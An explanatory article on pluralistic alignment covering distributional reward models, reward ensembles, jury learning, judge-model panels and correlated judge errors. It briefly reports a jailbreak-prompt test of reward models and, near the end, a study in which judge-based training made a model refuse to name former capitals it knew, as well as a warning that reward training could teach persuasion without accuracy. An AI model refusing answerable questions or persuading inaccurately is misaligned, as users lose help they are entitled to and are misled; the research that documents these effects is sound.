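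Some questions also need one consistent answer. If one user gets the answer that a doctor may help a patient die, and another gets the answer that this is always wrong, the model has no position that anyone could examine or challenge. Letting different groups win on different prompts can produce the same contradiction between closely related questions. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not fit issues that depend on one another. A developer could instead treat all the questions about assisted dying as a single decision and share out influence between topics.

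Dividing topics between groups also lets them trade. Suppose group 2 cares five times as much about assisted dying as about eating meat, and group 1 cares five times as much about eating meat as about assisted dying. If group 2 decides the first topic and group 1 the second, both do better than with a 60-40 mix on each. Approval votes don't record how much people care, so they can't be used to find such trades. Skowron's rules accept numerical values, but raters could then gain by exaggerating.

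A developer doesn't have to sort raters into groups by religion or nationality, because justified representation applies to any set of people who agree. But each group's share is based only on the people who took part. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 5% of the raters, a perfectly proportional rule gives it a 5% say.

The case for proportionality is strongest when the same people would otherwise lose every time. A developer can check this by recording who gave each label and counting how often each rater's side wins across topics. If people who lose on assisted dying usually win elsewhere, following the majority on each question already gives them a share of the decisions. If the same 40% lose on nearly everything, they have little reason to accept the results, and letting them decide some topics is easier to defend than giving every user a random answer.

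## What does a distributional reward keep that an average loses?

Suppose the two groups of raters score the responses about assisted dying from 0 to 10. Group 1, with 60% of raters, gives response A (yes, with reasons) a 10, and group 2 gives it a 0. Everyone gives response B (both sides, no verdict) a 6 and response C (a refusal) a 2. A and B both average 6, so a reward model that predicts the average gives the same reward to a response that everyone finds acceptable and one that 60% of raters love and 40% condemn.

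A distributional reward model predicts the spread of scores. It would give response A a 60% chance of a 10 and a 40% chance of a 0, and response B a 100% chance of a 6. A developer could then see that A divides people, even if nobody recorded which rater belongs to which group. But policy training needs one number per response, so the developer still has to decide how much the spread should affect that number.

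### Predicting a spread from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach as distributional preference learning. They write the utility of response $y$ as $u(y,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, such as the rater's identity or a lapse of attention. An ordinary reward model can give $y$ only one number, regardless of $z$, whereas distributional preference learning estimates how $u(y,z)$ varies with $z$.

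In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ for each response and treats the scores as a normal curve. The predicted share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. In the other version, the model predicts a histogram, with a probability for each of several fixed scores. The predicted share is the chance that a score drawn from one histogram exceeds a score drawn from the other, with ties counting half. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

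The shape of the distribution matters even when the mean and standard deviation are correct. A normal curve with A's true mean and standard deviation (6 and 4.9) predicts an even split between A and B because their means are equal, while the histogram predicts the correct 60-40 split.

To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves:

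$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}.$$

In the example, the three means are 6, 6 and 2, and their variance is 3.6. The variance among raters is 24 for A and 0 for the other two, an average of 8. So $r^2$ is $3.6/(3.6 + 8) = 0.31$, and the other 69% of the variance comes from differences among raters.

When tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the method with normal curves gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected that the pooled data mixed two criteria, although the model's input did not indicate this.

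They then took prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, such as a request for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response.

| Reward model | Training data | Ranks the harmful response higher | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
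| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Histogram, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the distributional models ranked responses by mean score, they preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. The improvement came entirely from ranking by the 1% quantile, the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. In the stop-sign example, the harmful response had a higher mean but also a wider spread, so its 1% quantile was lower than the safe response's. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how the reward models ranked existing pairs of responses, but did not train a chatbot on these rewards.

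### How much of the spread can comparisons reveal?

Both versions assume that a rater's scores for two responses are independent, as if different people had scored them. Suppose every rater slightly prefers a new wording of A to the original. The histogram model predicts that the new wording wins 76% of comparisons instead of 100%, because 24% of the time it pairs group 2's score for the new wording with group 1's score for the original.

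Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by treating the two scores as correlated during training, with a stronger correlation when more raters called the pair a tie. They also trained on every rater's label, including ties, and distinguished slight from strong preferences. They then measured how well each model could pick out pairs that seriously divided raters, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models, for which they took a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement, scored 0.40 to 0.49. The original 2023 method scored 0.55 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other, but was much worse than ordinary models at picking the preferred response. The corrected version scored 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy. A histogram model trained on individual 1-to-5 ratings scored 0.65, so even the best of these models often misses divisive pairs.

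The scale of the spread is also arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted shares unchanged. Because raters compare responses only within a prompt, the scaling factor could differ from one prompt to the next. Rescaling doesn't change the order of two responses to the same prompt, whether a developer ranks them by mean or by quantile. But a rule such as "abstain if the standard deviation exceeds 3" has no fixed meaning across prompts.

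Fang and colleagues solve this by asking raters two absolute questions about each response: does it pass a low threshold $\tau_1$, and does it pass a high threshold $\tau_2$? If the scores follow a normal curve, the shares of raters who say yes determine both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose 84% of raters put a response above 3 and 50% put it above 7. The mean is then 7. Since 84% of a normal curve lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean, that point is 3 and the standard deviation is 4.

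In their experiments, however, the answers came from another reward model or a judge model, which gave each response a single score. These labels record only whether that score passes each threshold, so they can't show how many people would say yes or how widely people's scores vary. Training on MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, gave up to 82% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 72% for an ordinary reward model, but some of that gain may be knowledge passed on from the stronger judge.

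### Scores with more than one peak

A normal curve has a single peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a response that some people love and others condemn. Several newer models allow more than one peak. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a probability for each rating on a scale, and treats several peaks as a sign that raters disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score for the response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can cluster in any pattern.

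Wang and colleagues checked these patterns against HelpSteer2, in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. For 24% of responses, the helpfulness ratings included both low and high scores. The model's predicted scores were on average 0.80 points from the real ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For ratings of correctness, the model did better than this baseline on one measure of distance and worse on two others.

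The model produced several peaks for 63% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the responses on which raters differed by at most one point. Several peaks therefore suggest that people disagree, but a developer who treated them as proof would often mistake near-agreement for a dispute.

The human ratings are themselves only a rough guide to the spread of opinion, because most datasets have just a few per response. If a population splits 60-40, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which used a dataset with many raters per item, reports that scores from reward models and judge models matched people's ratings less well when responses were close in quality or raters disagreed. Those are the cases where a developer would most want to rely on a predicted spread.

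### Several rewards that match the vote shares

A developer can also represent disagreement with several complete reward functions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define an ensemble as rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Each reward votes for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble's share for $y$ over $y'$ is

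$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. If $p^*$ is the true share of people who prefer $y$, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of responses from the model before this training.

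For assisted dying, an ensemble of two rewards matches every comparison exactly, which no single Bradley-Terry reward could do. One reward ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 0.6. The other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 0.4. An ensemble can also match a majority cycle, because each member's ranking is consistent even though the majority preferences are not.

The main theorem is that a small ensemble of rewards can approximate the population's vote shares. Suppose we draw $k$ people at random and give each one's reward a weight of $1/k$. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first response in a pair, the squared error in the ensemble's estimate of $p$ averages $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one possible draw must do as well as the average, so about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ rewards are enough to keep the mean squared error within $\varepsilon$, however large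 the population. With 25 rewards, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. The proof establishes that such an ensemble exists, but developers can't use it to find one because they don't know people's complete rewards. Halpern and colleagues also proved that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

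The method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains the next on the errors that remain, readjusts the weights and repeats. It needs several labels per comparison but no rater IDs or demographic groups. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four rewards matched vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward could, and the gains levelled off at around six rewards.

That comparison assumes that a single reward assigns all probability to the majority's preferred response, which gives a squared error of 0.16 on a 60-40 split. But a Bradley-Terry reward model also predicts the probability that each response is preferred, and a reward gap of 0.41 would predict the 60-40 split. The results therefore show an advantage over a policy that always picks the top response, but not over the probabilities an ordinary reward model can predict.

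The ensemble's members also may not correspond to real points of view. Different populations can produce the same vote shares, so an ensemble may match the shares on every comparison with rankings that nobody holds. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to match the shares. They also proved that a developer can remove outliers without losing much calibration, where an outlier is a reward that contradicts people more than twice as often as the best single reward does. This guarantee is weak where people disagree most. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of raters side with the majority, so even the best single reward contradicts a random rater at least 37% of the time, and a reward would have to contradict raters over 74% of the time to count as an outlier.

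### The single number comes back

To train a policy, a developer must turn each distribution into a number. For A and B, the choice of method decides the winner:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Median | 10 | 6 | A |
| 10% quantile | 0 | 6 | B |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 4.0 | 6 | B |

The median reflects the majority's judgment, and the 10% quantile reflects the judgment of the minority that objects. The distribution doesn't determine which rule to use. A developer who had already chosen the 10% quantile could train an ordinary reward model to predict it directly and get the same policy.

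With an ensemble, each policy still trains on a single number, the reward from one member. The developer must then decide which policy answers. Drawing one at random according to the weights gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. This lottery has all the difficulties of proportional policies. Halpern and colleagues say that calibration may be unsuitable for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

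Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use a more gradual rule to choose among responses that a model has already written. If $R$ is the satisfaction of a randomly chosen person, the value of a response is

$$V_b = -\frac{1}{b}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-bR}\big],$$

where a larger $b$ means more caution. With $b = 0.1$, A is worth 4.8 and B is worth 6. The difference between a response's mean and its value, 1.2 for A, is its risk premium, and a developer can exclude any response whose premium exceeds a set budget.

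Zou and colleagues derive this formula from the theory of decisions under risk. Park and colleagues proposed the same formula, with $\alpha = -b$, for combining different people's rewards. When the spread comes from differences in people's values, being cautious about it means giving extra weight to the people who are worst off. A developer who uses such a rule is therefore choosing a social welfare function, even if they present it as technical risk management.

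In Zou and colleagues' tests with human raters, one version of their method raised the average score from 7.56 to 8.08 and reduced the average standard deviation among raters from 0.67 to 0.55. The average score rose by about one point on the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement and by 0.1 on the fifth with the least. These results are encouraging, but a rule that lowered average satisfaction to protect a minority couldn't have raised the average score. The standard method must have been misjudging which responses people liked, and at least part of the gain came from avoiding those mistakes. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, which improved the choice of response by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. They used the plain mean for policy training.

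### What does the developer gain anyway?

An ordinary reward model's aggregation rule follows from the loss function and the sampling of responses, and few outsiders could say what it is. A developer who uses a distribution has to write the rule down, for example "we rank responses by the 10% quantile". People can then dispute that rule in a way they can't dispute a logistic loss. The developer can also change the rule without collecting new labels, and compare the responses each rule would choose.

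The rule can differ by topic. A developer might use the median for answer length, where the minority loses little, and a low quantile for requests that could endanger someone. Part of the disagreement then shifts to which rule each topic should get, but that is easier to discuss in public than thousands of individual comparisons.

A system can also treat a wide spread as a reason not to rely on the reward. When Wang and colleagues' model skipped the 30% of comparisons it was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest rose from 81% to 88% for helpfulness and from 74% to 79% for harmlessness. A developer could send the skipped cases to people, or train the policy to present several views on prompts where the scores have separate peaks.

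To find flaws in a test of chatbots, Zhang and colleagues ranked its prompts by predicted disagreement over the responses and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models had complied with the request and others had refused. The test's judge model favoured the response that complied in all 21, which penalised developers who had chosen a stricter policy on a disputed question.

### When the spread isn't disagreement

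Hidden context includes lapses of attention as well as values. If a response is so confusing that each rater gives it a 10 or a 0 depending on how they happen to read it, its histogram could look exactly like A's. Saravanan and colleagues found the same problem with forced choices, where anonymous comparisons can't distinguish a divided population from an inconsistent one. A cautious rule would mark both responses down, although only A has a group of people who consistently object to it.

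Spread can also come from the reward model's own uncertainty. *Z-Reward* (2026), which describes a reward model for images, treats the predicted distribution as the model's uncertainty about neighbouring ratings, not as a record of how people differ. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that spread can reflect model uncertainty. Abstaining also raised their model's accuracy at choosing correct answers to mathematics problems from 51% to 57%. Those problems have right answers, so the spread there can't have come from conflicting values.

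Zou and colleagues found a similar mixture. When they had no human ratings, they reworded a response slightly and measured how much its reward changed. The size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement among people, but the correlation fell to 0.41 after they controlled for average reward and length.

Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating all variety in a model's outputs as real disagreement. Variety from noise calls for repeated labels, variety from ignorance calls for more data, and variety from a conflict of values may call for an answer that sets out several views. Treating a model's uncertainty about a vaccine as a moral dispute will lead it to present a settled fact as a matter of opinion.

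### Who gets a veto?

Even if the spread is measured perfectly, someone must still decide how large a minority must be before it can block a response. With histograms, the quantile sets that size directly. Under the 1% quantile that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, a response that 98% of people score 10 and 2% score 0 has a value of 0, so it loses to a response that everyone scores 1. With a normal curve, the penalty is smaller, but the first response still gets only 6.5 and loses to one that everyone scores 7.

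A low quantile worked in the jailbreak experiment because the harmful responses were the ones the experimenters wanted to block. On assisted dying, the same rule could let 2% of raters block any response that mentions the option, and another 2% block any response that refuses to discuss it. If every response offends some group of that size, every 1% quantile is 0 and the rule scores all the responses the same. The rule also rewards exaggeration, because raters who think a response deserves a 4 can block it by giving it a 0.

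## Can a jury of people or models replace the average?

A distribution of scores shows how many people object to a response, but not who they are. If 40% of raters find a joke about disabled people offensive, a developer may want to know whether most of the disabled raters are among them. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers state openly whose judgments count by describing a jury and letting its members decide.

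### How jury learning works

The developer describes the jury by its seats. Six of twelve might go to women and six to men, or four might go to members of whichever group a comment is about. A program then takes four steps:

1. Predict how each rater in the dataset would score the new text.
2. Fill the seats at random with raters who fit the description.
3. Average the predicted scores of those jurors.
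4. Repeat with fresh draws (100 in the main test) and report the median of the averages.

The system predicts a rater's score much as a film recommender predicts a viewer's rating. A language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and training also finds numbers for each rater and each group the rater belongs to. A network combines these into a predicted score. Most raters in the dataset had labelled only about 20 texts, so the system also uses information from similar raters, but it can still learn how a person differs from their group.

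In the earlier question about assisted dying, group 1 (60% of raters) gives response A a 10, group 2 gives it a 0, and everyone gives response B a 6. A jury with seven seats for group 1 and five for group 2 gives A an average of 5.8, so B wins. With eight seats for group 1 and four for group 2, A averages 6.7 and wins. If the developer fills the twelve seats at random from the whole population, A wins in 44% of juries.

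A jury of this kind doesn't really replace the average, because its verdict is still close to a weighted average. But the developer chooses the weights and can publish them.

### What changed when moderators chose the jury?

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4. If any score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time. The table shows the average error in predicting one person's score for a new comment.

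| Model | All raters | Black raters | Asian raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, one prediction for everyone | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| Jury learning | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A version given raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of those juries. On average, these had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two random raters disagreed on those comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

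The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing different people, because the juries also used a better model. That model was more accurate than the standard classifier even at predicting the average score of a comment's actual raters. Isolating the effect of the people would require running the same model with a jury that matched the original pool.

### Who fills the seats?

Gordon and colleagues suggest letting outsiders challenge the composition of a published jury, and describe a program that finds the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. For the jury with seven seats for group 1, changing one seat would reverse it.

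But the method gives a developer no way to decide how to allocate the seats. Thirteen of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups attacked in the sample comments. On assisted dying, the people most affected might be dying patients, disabled people who fear pressure to die, or doctors who would have to take part. Giving any one of these groups extra seats may decide the verdict in advance.

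Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, deliberately or not, and could use the jury to avoid blame for a decision. Their jurors also never deliberate, so they can't change each other's minds. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the related term "jury pluralism" because a process can take input from many people and still produce an output that doesn't reflect their range of opinion.

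### Do predicted jurors speak for real people?

An average error of 0.61 is large on a scale from 0 to 4 where the cutoff between non-toxic and toxic is 1. Later models have improved on it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a method that matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested, with the clearest gains on safety judgments, where raters agreed least.

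Simulating individuals with a general-purpose language model seems harder. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave models examples of a person's past judgments and had them predict new ones. The models did better than chance, but not significantly better than always guessing the label that person used most often. A jury of such simulations would mostly give each member's usual label, regardless of the response being judged.

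Jury learning also uses one model to predict every juror's rating. If that model misses the sarcasm in a comment, it may mispredict all twelve jurors in every draw, and taking the median won't correct the error. And a person who once rated 20 comments for toxicity has not agreed to be a juror on assisted dying, a subject they may never have thought about.

### Has anyone trained on a jury's verdict?

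Gordon and colleagues used juries to classify comments, but a predicted verdict can also serve as a reward. *A theory of appropriateness* describes an earlier experiment in which neural networks learned to predict participants' votes, and reinforcement learning then found a policy that maximized simulated votes. The policy won a majority among new participants, so training on simulated votes can work, though we can infer little from that majority about how the minority fared.

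For language models, the most developed proposal concerns Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, suggest a reward model that predicts how various types of user would rate a note. The reward would not be the average of those ratings. The system models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

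$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is a general baseline, $i_u$ is the user's tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The reward would be $i_n$, the part of the note's appeal that viewpoint doesn't explain.

In a simplified case, 80% of users have $f_u = 1$ and rate a note 1, while the other 20% have $f_u = -1$ and rate it 0. The average is 0.8. If $\mu$ and $i_u$ are zero, the only exact fit is $i_n = f_n = 0.5$, so the note scores 0.5 and ranks below one that everybody rates 0.7. The smaller group counts as much as the larger one, which protects it but also lets it block notes that most people find useful. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on this score could learn to write in a bland, inoffensive style, or to persuade people without being accurate.

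Systems already in use, or close to it, keep people or a separate vote in the final decision. In *Supernotes* (2024), a simulated jury drawn at random from all raters scores notes drafted by a language model. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer, which includes a model post-trained on Community Notes data, produced 52% of the notes shown widely in June 2026. Human raters still decided which notes to show. A chatbot's answer has no such check, because the user reads it before anyone else can judge it.

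*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) has a jury of personal reward models choose among a language model's candidate responses when the model is used. The developer can then replace jurors as values change, without retraining the language model. But the developer still has to choose a voting rule, and that choice can change which response wins. Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with moral priorities set by hand. On a question about gender equality, a jury mixed from all three centuries most often elected one response under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and a different one under Borda and Copeland.

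### Panels of judge models

Developers also use "jury" for a panel of judge models that score the same response. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested such panels as a source of reward. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical prompts, keeping the rubrics fixed and changing only the judges. They scored the trained models on HealthBench, a test made up of medical conversations.

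| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone (the worst of five judges) | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone (the best of five) | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without disputed responses | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights without disputed responses | 0.364 |

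Changing the judge moved the score by 0.043, about as much as training with the worst judge raised it over no training. Plain averaging of two judges did worse than using the better one alone.

Each judge model's confidence weight comes from the probabilities it assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5. If $V_j$ is the variance of judge $j$'s rating, the judge's weight is $1/(1+V_j)$. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 1 and 5. The first judge has a weight of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The weighted average of their expected ratings is 3.83, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

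Confidence weights alone didn't help. The gain came when Liu and colleagues also dropped responses whose two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. They gave each dropped response the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so training pushed the model neither towards it nor away from it.

This result is promising but fragile. With whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, dropping disputed responses gave a score of only 0.295, worse than either judge alone. Changing the threshold from 30% to 25% or 35% erased the gain for the other pair. The medical threshold was also chosen using 1,000 of the conversations in the final test, which favours the chosen setting. On science questions, which had separate tuning and test sets, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that could be due to chance.

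### Should training skip what judges dispute?

When two judges disagree about the dose of a drug, at least one is wrong, so skipping the response avoids training on a mistake. But judges can disagree about assisted dying even if both understood the response.

Suppose one judge model represents each group in the example. The two judges score response A at 10 and 0, B at 6 and 6, and C (a refusal) at 2 and 2. The rule drops A because the judges disagree about it. B and C average 4, so training pushes the model towards B and away from C. A plain average would also have pushed the model slightly towards A, since A's average of 5 is above the average of 4.3 for all three responses. Dropping disputed responses therefore favours the answer that neither side minds, even though nobody decided that it should.

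The rule measures disagreement by the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, so in a larger panel one dissenter is enough for the filter to discard a response. If nine judges condemn a response that helps someone track a former partner and a tenth approves of it, training no longer discourages that response. Liu and colleagues warn of the opposite case, in which the filter discards a response because one judge spotted a danger that the others missed.

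Skipping also affects some criteria more than others. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judge models check AI-written research reports against 931 criteria. The judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis but only 14–15% of those about depth or listing the right items. Moral criteria are probably more like critical analysis than like listing the right items.

Other ways of handling disagreement also suit facts better than values. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability for each item and weights them by that reliability, but on a moral question "reliable" can only mean that a judge tends to agree with the people who supplied the reference labels. *JuryProbe* (2026) checks risky approvals of factual claims against evidence, but evidence alone can't settle a conflict of values.

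### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known argument for deciding by panel is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of jurors vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each juror is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

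If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the jury grows. With $p = 0.6$, it is 65% for three jurors, 73% for nine and 98% for 101.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a majority of 101 randomly chosen people will also prefer A 98% of the time, but if neither answer is correct, this shows only that a sample of this size usually identifies the more common preference. People who think moral questions do have correct answers can still appeal to the theorem, but they need a reason to believe that the average juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If a common prejudice lowers $p$, each juror's probability of being right, to 0.4, a larger jury is less accurate, with a majority of nine jurors right 27% of the time and a majority of 101 right only 2% of the time.

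The jurors' errors must also be independent. If all nine copy the same newspaper, their majority is no more reliable than the newspaper.

### How independent are judge models?

Models from different companies learn from overlapping text and go through similar post-training, so they may well make the same mistakes. To measure this, researchers record which items each judge gets wrong and calculate the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between judges' errors. A panel of $k$ judges then carries about as much information as

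$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. However many judges join, this number can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$ unless the newcomers lower the correlation.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses.

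| Study | Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five smaller open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading and five smaller models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

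Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

A panel whose errors are more independent isn't necessarily more accurate. The errors of the three leading models were the least independent, but their majority was right 93% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. Shared errors can still make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons between two systems, counting every vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant winner, while a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

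They couldn't identify the cause of the correlation. Sharing a model family or a style of prompt didn't consistently increase it, and further training on preferences slightly reduced it. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and three judges, each right 97% of the time, err independently. All three would seem to fail on the mislabelled items, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.56 measured for the leading models.

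Kohli's figures have a related difficulty. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. When the judges all sided with a large minority of people, the study counted this as a shared error, though it could be a shared opinion. For moral questions, a shared opinion is no more reassuring, because it suggests that a panel of nine judges may contain only about two points of view, whereas the same measure gave 5.8 for human raters.

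### Training can amplify a shared blind spot

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined what happens when such judges supply the reward. They trained two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", and a judge decided which answers to accept. To discourage guessing, they made the judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

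One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. It gave these answers slightly lower confidence than others, though it didn't rate them as wrong. After training, one of the models refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, including ones that never appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly. In a separate test, they changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

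Taking a majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, didn't help. The two models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals whose answers they had known. The judges shared a slight doubt, so the majority vote kept it, and training turned it into near-total refusal. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

If judge models are slightly less likely to accept one kind of moral answer, such as answers based on religious reasons, training might suppress that kind in the same way. The experiment doesn't establish this, since it covered only short factual answers. One attempt used a task about refusing requests, but it couldn't test the idea because the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category. Still, Yue and Vance recommend a precaution that takes little effort. Before training, a developer can have the panel score answers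 that people have already judged acceptable, sort them by kind, and look for kinds that the panel mostly rejects.
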